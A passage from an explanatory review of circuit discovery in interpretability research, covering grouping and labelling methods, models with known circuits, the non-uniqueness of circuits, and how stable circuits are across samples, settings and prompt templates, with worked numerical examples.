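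Removing most of the other groups individually changed almost nothing. Some, such as "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids", concern other states and presumably matter more on other questions. Others may have substitutes, as M and R do, but Arora and colleagues don't report removing groups in combination. They also don't test whether the few important groups are sufficient by themselves.

The results were similar in a larger model, Qwen3 32B. Removing either of two groups brought "Austin" below 3%, while removing any one of the other 14 left it above 99%.

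The same groups did not always have corresponding effects on other questions. After "capital city first token" was removed, the state's name was the top answer for California and Georgia too, although the model already seems to prefer "Georgia" to "Atlanta" with nothing removed. But removing "Los Angeles California" lowered "Sacramento" only to 89.1%, compared with about 93% or 94% after most other removals. This group therefore mattered far less than its Texas counterpart, "Dallas Texas", so the circuit for one state does not fully carry over to the others.

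Addition was harder to disrupt. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and divided the neurons into 256 groups. On 18 + 24, neither removing nor doubling any single group changed the top answer from 42. Many groups seem to represent partial rules, such as "the sum is even", so the others may supply enough information when one is missing.

### Grouping by probe prompts

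Probe prompting groups nodes by how they respond to specially written prompts. The researcher lists the concepts that the original question might involve and writes a short prompt about each, such as "A city in Texas is Dallas" or "The capital of Texas is Austin". The researcher then records where in each prompt a feature's activation peaks. Features that peak on "Texas" wherever the word occurs go into a "Texas" supernode. Features that peak on "is" just before "Austin" go into a "say Austin" supernode.

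The probes can show that a feature's label fits only the original question. Two features might both respond to "Dallas" in that question, but on the probes one may still respond to "Dallas" while the other responds to "city" or "is". ADAG's profiles could not show this difference unless its dataset were similarly varied.

The method relies on recordings, however, so it provides no direct evidence of what a feature changes. A feature that peaks just before "Austin" may promote "Austin", suppress it or, like D before "minutes", have no effect on it. Y and Z could end up in the same supernode because they respond to the same words. The list of concepts also limits the result, since a feature for a concept that isn't on the list will get the nearest available name or none.

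### What a label can prove

ADAG labels its groups with language models. One model writes candidate descriptions of a group's average profile, and another predicts the profile from each description. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight hand-made supernodes from the Texas circuit. For input attributions, the expert's descriptions scored 0.78 on average and the machine's 0.77. For output contributions, the expert's scored 0.65 and the machine's 0.81. The machine's scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best of 20 attempts.

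A high score shows that the description fits the group's average effect, but the neurons may still not belong together. Suppose half the neurons in a group raise only "Austin" by 2 and the other half raise only "Texas" by 2. The group raises each by 1 on average, so the description "raises Austin and Texas equally" would predict the average perfectly but be false of every neuron. Arora and colleagues don't report describing and scoring random groups from the same circuit as a control. This would be useful because every prompt in the dataset asks about a state capital, so even random groups might get sensible labels about geography.

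The labels are also unstable. ADAG's final labels come from another language model, which shortens the descriptions to a few words, and the same numbered groups have different names in two of the paper's lists. One group is "Los Angeles California" in the first list and "state tokens" in the second. In Qwen3 32B, the answer "Austin" depends on two groups, one of which is labelled "Sacramento S-capitals". Arora and colleagues describe it as a broad group for capitals, which fits its effect much better than the label does.

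In the addition results, the group labelled "sums near 42" is active mainly when the sum is around 40 or 140, so its label describes its activity well. But on 18 + 24, removing the group left the answer 42 at 93.8%, about the same as removing most other groups. Removing a group labelled "correct large addition" caused the largest drop, to 70.3%.

A label is more useful when it gives a testable prediction. If the label "capital city first token" is right, the model should stop naming capitals when that group is removed, and this happened on all three questions in the published results. Those questions were among the 50 used to form the groups, so a stricter test would use new questions, ideally with different wording.

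People also choose the prompts, the outputs to explain and the score below which a neuron is dropped from the circuit, all before any labelling begins. Arora and colleagues set the number of groups by hand too, at 64 for capitals and 256 for addition. With only 16 groups for the 50 questions about capitals, most states could not have had their own group, and "Dallas Texas" might have been merged into a group for southern cities. ADAG also assigns each neuron to exactly one group, as Leiden does at any one resolution. Tigges and colleagues sort a neuron's separate firings into modes, so a neuron can belong to more than one.

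## Models with known circuits, and proofs about uniqueness

Researchers cannot check a circuit found in an ordinary language model against a known correct one, since even circuits traced by hand may contain mistakes. One remedy is to test discovery methods on models deliberately built with a known mechanism. Such tests assume that each behaviour has one correct circuit, but exhaustive searches of very small networks have cast doubt on that.

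### Circuits that someone put there

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-readable program into transformer weights. Whoever wrote the program knows the mechanism, so they can check whether a circuit discovery method's answer is correct. But compiled transformers are very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in compiled transformers are zero, and that nothing in these models is in superposition.

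Gupta and colleagues therefore trained more realistic transformers to follow the same programs. They assigned each step of a program to particular attention heads or MLP layers, and trained for three things at once:

1. The transformer gives the right output.
2. If someone replaces a step's value with its value on another input, in both the program and the assigned component, the two outputs still agree.
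3. If someone does the same to a component with no assigned step, the output doesn't change.

An earlier training method lacked the third condition, so unassigned components could still affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the assigned component does so correctly. Two unassigned components might add x and −x, which cancel out until someone intervenes on one of them.

The collection has 86 models, 85 with compiled programs and one with a simplified indirect-object circuit. Gupta and colleagues tested five discovery methods on 16 of them, measuring how reliably each method ranked true edges above false ones. ACDC did best overall, and EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain EAP did poorly. But ranking edges well is easier than recovering a whole circuit. When Yin and colleagues later used the same collection, both methods they compared missed about half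 of the true edges.

Even in a model with a known circuit, which components matter depends on the type of intervention. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only components in the circuit affected the model's output. Replacing activations with zeros showed that some components outside the circuit also had an effect, because training had made their outputs constant but not zero.

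### Making the circuits simple

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make whatever mechanism a model learned easy to read, rather than choosing the mechanism themselves. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

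They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. An algorithm learned which nodes to keep, minimising the error on the task and the size of the circuit together, and held the other nodes at their average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with a similar loss on ordinary code. (A "dense" model here is one with almost no zero weights.)

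Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and traced them by hand, spending about a day on each. One closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In this circuit, one neuron is active on either kind of mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

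Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If this explanation is right, the model should wrongly close long nested lists with one bracket, because the average falls as the list grows. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.15 and each opening bracket counts as 1. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model should predict two closing brackets. In 40 tokens they average 0.05, so it should predict only one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does make this mistake on long lists, and so do dense models of similar ability.

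That prediction is better evidence than the size of the circuit, because these models have no known correct circuits to check against. Gao and colleagues still had to find the circuits by removing nodes, which can itself give misleading results.

### Pruning can create a circuit

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on three English tasks. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, and the advantage was less consistent on the third. Drori then gave the pruning algorithm the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

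The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the algorithm must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else. Every removal changes what the remaining nodes receive, so an algorithm can choose removals that produce behaviour the intact model never had. In one of Drori's circuits for the sensible task, an attention head spreads its attention evenly over the sentence, although in the intact model it attends strongly to the name.

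Pruning also found the wrong circuit for a real ability. In prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next pronoun should match the gender of the first name. The two names always had opposite genders in the prompts used for pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On such prompts, the intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when choosing between "him" and "her", but many pruned circuits gave it almost none.

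Drori replaced removed activations with zeros, where Gao and colleagues had used averages. Zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori concedes that averages might have given more faithful ones. The results are evidence against pruning, not against training sparse models. They don't refute the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted a mistake by the unpruned model.

### Do learned features recover the real units?

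Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a model with known units but unknown circuits. They trained a five-layer transformer on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. The output of each MLP layer is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, the kind of decomposition that sparse autoencoders and transcoders try to find.

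The neurons were much easier to describe than those in a dense model with the same loss. Given a description, a language model could tell whether a neuron was active on a passage 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the dense model's neurons. Korznikov and colleagues then trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, setting both the number of units and the number of active units in each to the correct values.

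| Measure | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Error in reproducing the layer's output | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest learned one | 0.465 | 0.709 |

The transcoder did better, probably because it had to learn how the layer transforms its input as well as what it outputs. But a cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so although the transcoder reproduced the layer's output almost perfectly, its units were often quite different from the real ones.

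Learned features can also get the steps of a computation wrong. Researchers at Anthropic had noted on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that a transcoder's mechanism can differ from the model's even when the model only computes absolute values. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) used a network with hand-set weights that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

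where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer works out the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, which wrote the final answer directly. In the real network, removing the single second-layer neuron destroys the answer.

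The training objective encourages this shortcut because it penalises active features, but letting an active feature write to one more layer adds very little to the penalty. Ameisen and colleagues had acknowledged that cross-layer features can hide a step-by-step process, and in this network they certainly do. Gemma-2-2B shows signs of the same problem. Nearly all of the cross-layer features' contribution to its top prediction came from the first two layers, whereas with ordinary transcoders the contribution was spread evenly over the layers. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the real circuits in Gemma.

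Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested cross-layer transcoders on the "greater than" task in GPT-2 small. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had partly worked out the mechanism in 2023 by finding MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and looked at how the most influential features behaved with other starting years.

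The features only partly matched the earlier account. Some did promote larger numbers, but one of the strongest promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year was, and another affected the prediction only when the starting year was 11. Goodfire also found features with no clear counterpart in the earlier account, including one that promotes even numbers after odd ones. Goodfire acknowledges that using a single prompt to select the features may have caused some of the differences. And because the earlier account also came from circuit discovery, a mismatch doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

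### Ranking methods on ordinary models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), has a public leaderboard for circuit discovery. Its two main measures don't require a known circuit. A method ranks a model's edges, and the benchmark calculates the faithfulness, f, of circuits of many sizes. If Cₖ is the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the measures are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

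CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's performance is from the full model's, in either direction, so 0 is best. The table shows how the two metrics can rank circuits differently, using averages over four circuit sizes in place of the integrals.

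| Method | f at 25% | f at 50% | f at 75% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Method B leaves out components that suppress the right answer, so its circuits outperform the full model. CPR therefore ranks B above A, while CMD does the reverse. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CPR to find the parts that make a model good at a task, and CMD to explain everything the model does, including its mistakes.

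*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can give a correct result a worse score. If a method correctly gives the Negative Name Mover Heads large negative scores and ranks by absolute size, those heads enter the circuit early. They lower f, which can make CMD worse.

Makou and colleagues report that the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs had the best average in the original comparison. In 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that RelP performed best among attribution methods on the benchmark. These rankings show which methods find faithful circuits, but a faithful circuit can still be the wrong one, as Drori's circuits were.

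### One small network, several circuits

If a model has several equally good circuits for the same behaviour, even a perfect search can't identify "the" circuit. Consider a network, made up for this illustration, that computes a XOR b for inputs of 0 or 1. It has four neurons:

p = ReLU(a + b)

q = ReLU(2a + 2b − 1)

s = ReLU(a − b)

t = ReLU(b − a)

The output is 1 if 3p − 2q + s + t is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

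| a, b | p | q | s | t | 3p − 2q | s + t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons p and q
 and neurons s and t can each give the right answer without the other pair, so they form two error-free circuits of the same size with no neuron in common. Adding s, t or both to p and q gives three more error-free circuits. Choosing the smallest of the five still leaves two.

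The circuit of p and q also has more than one reading. If a researcher treats p as "on" from 1 upwards and q as "on" only at 3, then p means "at least one input is 1", q means "both inputs are 1", and the output is "p and not q". If the researcher instead treats p as "on" only at 2 and q as "on" from 1 upwards, the neurons swap meanings and the output is "q and not p". Both readings fit every activation in the table.

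An intervention can rule out the second reading. On the input 0, 1, a researcher can replace p's value with 2, its value on 1, 1. Under the second reading, both neurons are now on and the output should be 0, but 3p − 2q is 4, so the output is 1. Interventions inside each circuit don't decide between the two algorithms, though. Neurons p and q compute "at least one but not both", while s and t compute "only a or only b", and each account passes every such test when a researcher runs its circuit alone.

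Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched trained networks in this way. For one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, they enumerated every possible circuit and found 85 that made no errors, each with about 536 consistent readings on average. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

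As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation. Enumeration is as conclusive as a proof for these networks, but it doesn't show that every network is ambiguous.

The counts also depend on a lenient standard, under which a circuit needs only to reproduce the outputs. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would reject both two-neuron circuits in the example, because the model still works without p and q. Only the full network passes, so the circuit is unique but no simpler than the model.

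### Finding the smallest circuit

Even when a smallest circuit exists, finding it may be impractical. A network with 30 neurons has about a billion subsets of neurons, and each additional neuron doubles the number. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) indicating that circuit discovery is computationally hard in itself, not just for current algorithms. Such hardness results usually concern the worst case, so fast methods may still work well on trained language models, but a circuit found by a fast search isn't necessarily the smallest one.

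### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model, even if other explanations would work equally well. Physics offers a precedent, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

The reply works if the competing explanations give the same results for everything a researcher wants to use them for, but two error-free circuits may not. In the small XOR network, both two-neuron circuits predict every output, yet switching off p and q would not stop the behaviour. Drori's two pronoun rules matched on every prompt used for pruning but differed on new ones. A researcher can therefore accept several explanations for one purpose and still need to choose between them for another.

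Some questions are about the mechanism itself, such as whether a model works out an intermediate step or looks up the answer. If the model does work out the step, a cross-layer transcoder that omits it leads a researcher to the wrong answer, even if it predicts the output perfectly.

### From toy models to ordinary ones

Gupta and colleagues regard their collection as a worst-case test, because a method that fails on small models with a single task won't be reliable on large ones. That may be too strict. They found that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because of the unusual training, and suggest that this is why plain EAP did badly. Its failure may therefore not predict how it performs on ordinary models. A method that succeeds on these small models may also still fail on a language model, which performs many tasks with the same components.

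Sparse models give some direct evidence about dense ones. One example is the mistake that both make on long lists. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on colons had a weaker effect. The results show that the two models can share a representation, but because they trained the sparse model to match the dense one, the results don't show that an ordinary model would use the same circuit.

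Sparse and dense models differ greatly in other respects. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP to imitate their sparse one, each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models.

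It is less clear how much of the ambiguity in toy networks carries over to language models. Training a network on up to four logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. A language model has to learn far more, but it also has far more neurons. Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

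Makou and colleagues found different but interchangeable circuits for a single task in five language models, so the problem isn't confined to toy models. They also trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two tasks used different groups of components, and circuit discovery correctly found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

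## Repeating the search on new samples, settings and models

Most researchers search for a circuit once, using one set of prompts and one choice of settings. If a second search finds different neurons or edges, the method may be noisy, or the model may compute the answer in more than one way. Readers can't distinguish these explanations from a single published circuit.

### A circuit as an estimate

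Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, compare circuit discovery to estimating an average from a sample. The researcher wants to know how much an edge e matters across all prompts of some kind, but can test only n of them:

estimated importance of e = (1/n) Σ S(e, xᵢ, xᵢ′)

where S is the effect of patching the edge on the clean prompt xᵢ with its value from the corrupted prompt xᵢ′. A selection rule then keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

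The effect of an edge varies a lot between prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured this effect exactly in GPT-2 small, by patching every edge on individual prompts, and found that the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With gradient estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.300 and 0.295, each with a standard deviation of 0.15 across prompts, and the circuit has room for only one of them. On 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.15/√100 = 0.015. If the two effects vary independently, the weaker edge scores higher about 41% of the time. On 10,000 prompts, that falls to about 1%. Because the selection rule includes one edge and drops the other however small the difference in score, two circuits can look quite different even when their edges' scores are nearly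 the same.

### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure of agreement between two searches is the Jaccard index. Take two searches on the baking sentences:

- First search: O → M, O → R, M → output, R → output
- Second search: O → M, M → output, R → output, D → output

The two circuits share three edges and have five distinct edges in total, so the index is 3/5 = 0.6, although each circuit shares three quarters of its edges with the other. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.56 means they share about 72% of their edges, and 0.80 means about 89%. The index also falls when the sizes differ, so a circuit of four edges that lies inside a circuit of eight scores only 0.5.

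Large circuits can overlap a lot by chance. If two circuits each keep a random share k of all the units, their overlap index will be about k/(2 − k). That is close to zero for circuits of 20 edges out of 32,000, but 0.54 for circuits that keep 70% of the components. Seth and colleagues found overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across three random seeds, but their circuits were of that larger size, so the overlaps are less impressive than they look.

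### New prompts and new wording

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search with the gradient method EAP-IG and varied the prompts in three ways. For resampling, they drew 100 datasets from the original with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets of the same kind, and they reworded the prompts, except for the subject-verb sentences, which are very simple. The table gives the average Jaccard index between the circuits.

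| Task and model | Resampled | Newly generated | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
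| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average index under resampling is above 0.8. The only circuit that passes is the one for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, which has a single edge.

Oddly, rewording the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. But the circuits also differed in quality. In Llama-3.2-1B, the indirect-object circuits from resampled data gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 16% for the circuits from reworded data. Something besides the wording must have differed, so the table isn't good evidence that wording matters less than sampling.

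Those error rates suggest that some of the instability may come from failed searches. A search that fails to find a working circuit may well return a different faulty one each time, which would show little about circuits that do work. But failed searches can't explain all the instability. On the "greater than" task, the circuits in the two Llama models disagreed with the full model on only 21% of prompts, yet their overlap under resampling was just 0.42 and 0.33.

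### New settings

Méloux and colleagues then kept the prompts fixed and varied the method, trying seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and replacement value in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. On the "greater than" task, six of the seven circuits had error rates of 19% or 20%, but overlaps with the median circuit were as low as 0.09. On the indirect-object task, overlaps were as low as 0.07, but the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, so changing a few edges greatly affected the overlap. On subject-verb agreement, every overlap was at least 0.53.

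When Méloux and colleagues corrupted inputs to GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the token embeddings, the circuits they found also changed with the amount of noise. An edge that carries the effect of a small disturbance need not carry the effect of a large one. Searches at different noise levels therefore test somewhat different properties of the model, so the change in circuits is not an error in the search.

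Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the "greater than" task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits. The most common edge, from one of the last MLP layers to the logits, appeared in 91.5% of them, and 94 edges appeared in at least 30%. A circuit may therefore have a core of edges that recur reliably, along with others that appear only sometimes. The Jaccard index can't show this because it counts every edge equally. Publishing how often each edge recurs would be more useful than publishing one circuit.

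### CEAP

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the way EAP-IG averages gradients. EAP-IG moves the input from corrupted to clean in K equal steps. If gₖ is the gradient at step k and aₖ is the activation on the edge, its score is

EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) × (1/K) Σ gₖ

This gives every step the same weight, even though the activation may change a great deal in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), weights each gradient by the change in activation during that step:

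CEAP: Σ gₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Suppose edge A adds min(1, a) to the output, where a is its activation, and edge B adds 0.5b, where b is its activation. Over ten steps, a rises from 0 to 1 in the first step and then slowly to 2 in the other nine, while b rises steadily from 0 to 1.

| Edge | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

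EAP-IG ranks B above A, although A has twice the effect. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is the sum of a separate contribution from each edge, CEAP's kind of score always ranks the edges correctly, while EAP-IG's does not always do so. The guarantee does not cover edges that interact. For an OR gate, CEAP and EAP-IG give the same wrong estimates of the effect of patching one neuron.

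The theorem also doesn't predict that CEAP will find more stable circuits, because a method can make the same mistake on every sample. Wu and colleagues' evidence for stability comes from experiments with two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. For each task they took about 10,000 prompts, drew four samples of 1,000, searched for a circuit in each and computed the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much. They were also about as faithful as EAP-IG's, so the stability did not come from repeatedly selecting irrelevant edges. But each comparison rests on only four circuits, and Wu and colleagues ran it separately for each sentence template. This excludes variation between templates, which turned out to be large.

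### One task, several templates

Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in different templates, and found a circuit for each prompt separately. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between the groups. Circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

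Averaging over a mixture of templates can hide this completely. For example, edge A might score 1 on the first template and 0 on the second, edge B the opposite, and edge C 0.6 on both. In an even mixture, A and B average 0.5 and C averages 0.6. A search for a one-edge circuit would always choose C, although A matters more on the first template and B matters more on the second. The search would be repeatable, but its result would describe neither mechanism. High overlap between the circuits found on different samples therefore doesn't prove that the model has a single circuit for the task.

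Low overlap between circuits does not establish Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the models use redundant algorithms where one would be enough. Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges were interchangeable, so separate sets of edges may still carry out the same computation.

Models trained to have few connections also used different circuits for different templates. Wu and colleagues found this by running CEAP on the sparse models for Python code that Gao and colleagues had trained at OpenAI. The overlap between templates increased as the models became sparser, but so did the overlap between different tasks, so the models may just have been using the same few parts for more purposes.

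### Extreme scores on single prompts

A circuit can also score well on average but very badly on particular prompts. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and the ideal value of 1. On one subject-verb agreement sentence, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 for a larger one.

They attribute such values mainly to division by a very small number. Faithfulness divides the circuit's change in output by the full model's change. If the full model's output changes by 0.8 on one prompt and the circuit's by 0.6, the unfaithfulness is |1 − 0.6/0.8| = 0.25. If the model's output changes by 0.01 on another prompt and the circuit's by 0.21, the circuit is again off by 0.2, but the unfaithfulness is |1 − 0.21/0.01| = 20.

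In their experiments, the worst scores came from prompts on which the model barely distinguished the right answer from the wrong one. The gap between circuit and model before division tended to be smaller on these prompts. A researcher who sees enormous variation between prompts should look at the undivided gaps before deciding that the circuit has failed.

### Voting across many searches

One response to instability is to run the search many times and keep only what recurs. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this into a procedure with a mathematical guarantee:

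1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each unit is in the circuit.
3. Keep a unit if the counts show, with high statistical confidence, that the search would include it in more than a share τ of such runs.
4. Reject a unit if the search would exclude it equally consistently, and leave it undecided otherwise. The final circuit omits undecided units.

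The guarantee covers any combination of up to r added, removed or replaced examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so r = 1. Anani and colleagues describe the resulting circuit as provably unchanged by one edit, but their proof shows only that a majority of runs would still include the unit. In the worst case, one edit could lower the share of runs that include a unit from 0.95 to 0.95 − (1 − 0.6) = 0.55. That is still a majority, but a researcher who repeated the whole procedure on the edited dataset would leave the unit undecided, and it would drop out of the circuit.

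Anani and colleagues ran the procedure with 40 random seeds and obtained an average Jaccard index of 0.973. The circuits were for 100 ImageNet categories, such as "digital watch", in an image classifier rather than a language model. The seeds changed only which examples the procedure deleted, while the network and the original dataset stayed the same. Each circuit already summarised 1,000 searches, so high agreement between seeds is expected. The figure isn't comparable with the 0.56 that Méloux and colleagues found for single searches on resampled prompts.

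Anani and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small, but they don't report the overlap between seeds for that model. On three language tasks, the certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary EAP-IG circuits and had 38% to 75% fewer edges. The guarantees look much stronger, covering up to 50 edits on the "greater than" task with prompts of the original kind. To get them, they deleted each of 100 prompts with a probability of 0.99, which leaves one prompt on average. The vote therefore mostly identifies edges that recur in circuits for single prompts, which is useful but different from searching for a circuit over the full dataset.

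If a search works by averaging a score over examples, researchers can repeat it with little extra computation by calculating each example's score once and reusing it in every subset. On the image network, 1,000 searches took 2.4 seconds this way, compared with 1.0 second for a single search. Researchers could have used this method to report the stability of many published circuits.

### When the edges change but the effect does not

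Whether instability matters depends on how the researcher wants to use the circuit. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits to steer a model away from toxic text or from agreeing with whatever the user believes. It connects learned features in different layers if they are active together and their output vectors point in similar directions. In each layer, it then averages the output vectors of the connected features and adds a multiple of the average to the residual stream.

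They repeated the search in Gemma-2-2B with two new random draws of prompts. The table compares the two results.

| | Toxicity | Agreeing with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index of the edges | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Average cosine similarity of the steering directions | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The steering directions agreed better than the edges because each direction is an average, and replacing a few features changes the average less than it changes the set. If a new search replaces two of ten features, and all the old and new output vectors are equal in length and at right angles to one another, the two averages have a cosine similarity of 0.8, while the Jaccard index of the features is only 0.67. The cosine similarity is higher if the replacements point in similar directions to the originals. The effect on the model's behaviour was also nearly the same in both runs.

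Two draws give only one pair to compare, and other comparisons were less favourable. The new edges overlapped with those from the original division of the prompts by only 0.43 for toxicity and 0.22 for agreement. The corresponding figures for the directions were 0.83 and 0.77. When Saadatinia and colleagues kept the prompts that show the model agreeing with the user and replaced only the contrasting prompts with others of the same kind, the cosine similarity fell to 0.45 and most of the steering effect disappeared. For toxicity, using unrelated web text as the contrast cut the edge overlap to 0.07, but steering kept about 70% of its effect.

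### Noise or several routes

Two searches of the same model can find different units for at least three reasons. The scores may be noisy, the model may have routes that can substitute for each other, or different prompts may use different routes. Removing the units that only one search found can help to tell these reasons apart.

| Reason for the disagreement | Remove units found only by search 1 | Remove units found only by search 2 | Remove both sets |
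|---|---|---|---|
| Noise about minor units | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Two substitute routes | Little effect | Little effect | The behaviour fails |
| Different routes for different prompts | Fails on some prompts | Fails on other prompts | Fails on both kinds |

The small XOR network shows the pattern that substitute routes produce. One search might return neurons p and q and another s and t, giving a Jaccard index of zero. Removing either pair alone does no harm, but removing both makes the output always 0, which is wrong for two of the four inputs.

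A larger sample can also test whether the disagreement comes from random sampling error, which shrinks as the number of prompts grows. If sampling error is the cause, the overlap should approach 1. If the overlap levels off well below 1, there is another cause, although it can take a very large sample to distinguish two routes of almost equal strength from noise. Directly patching the disputed edges removes the error from gradient estimates. Running the search on one template at a time shows whether the disagreement comes from mixing prompts that the model handles differently.

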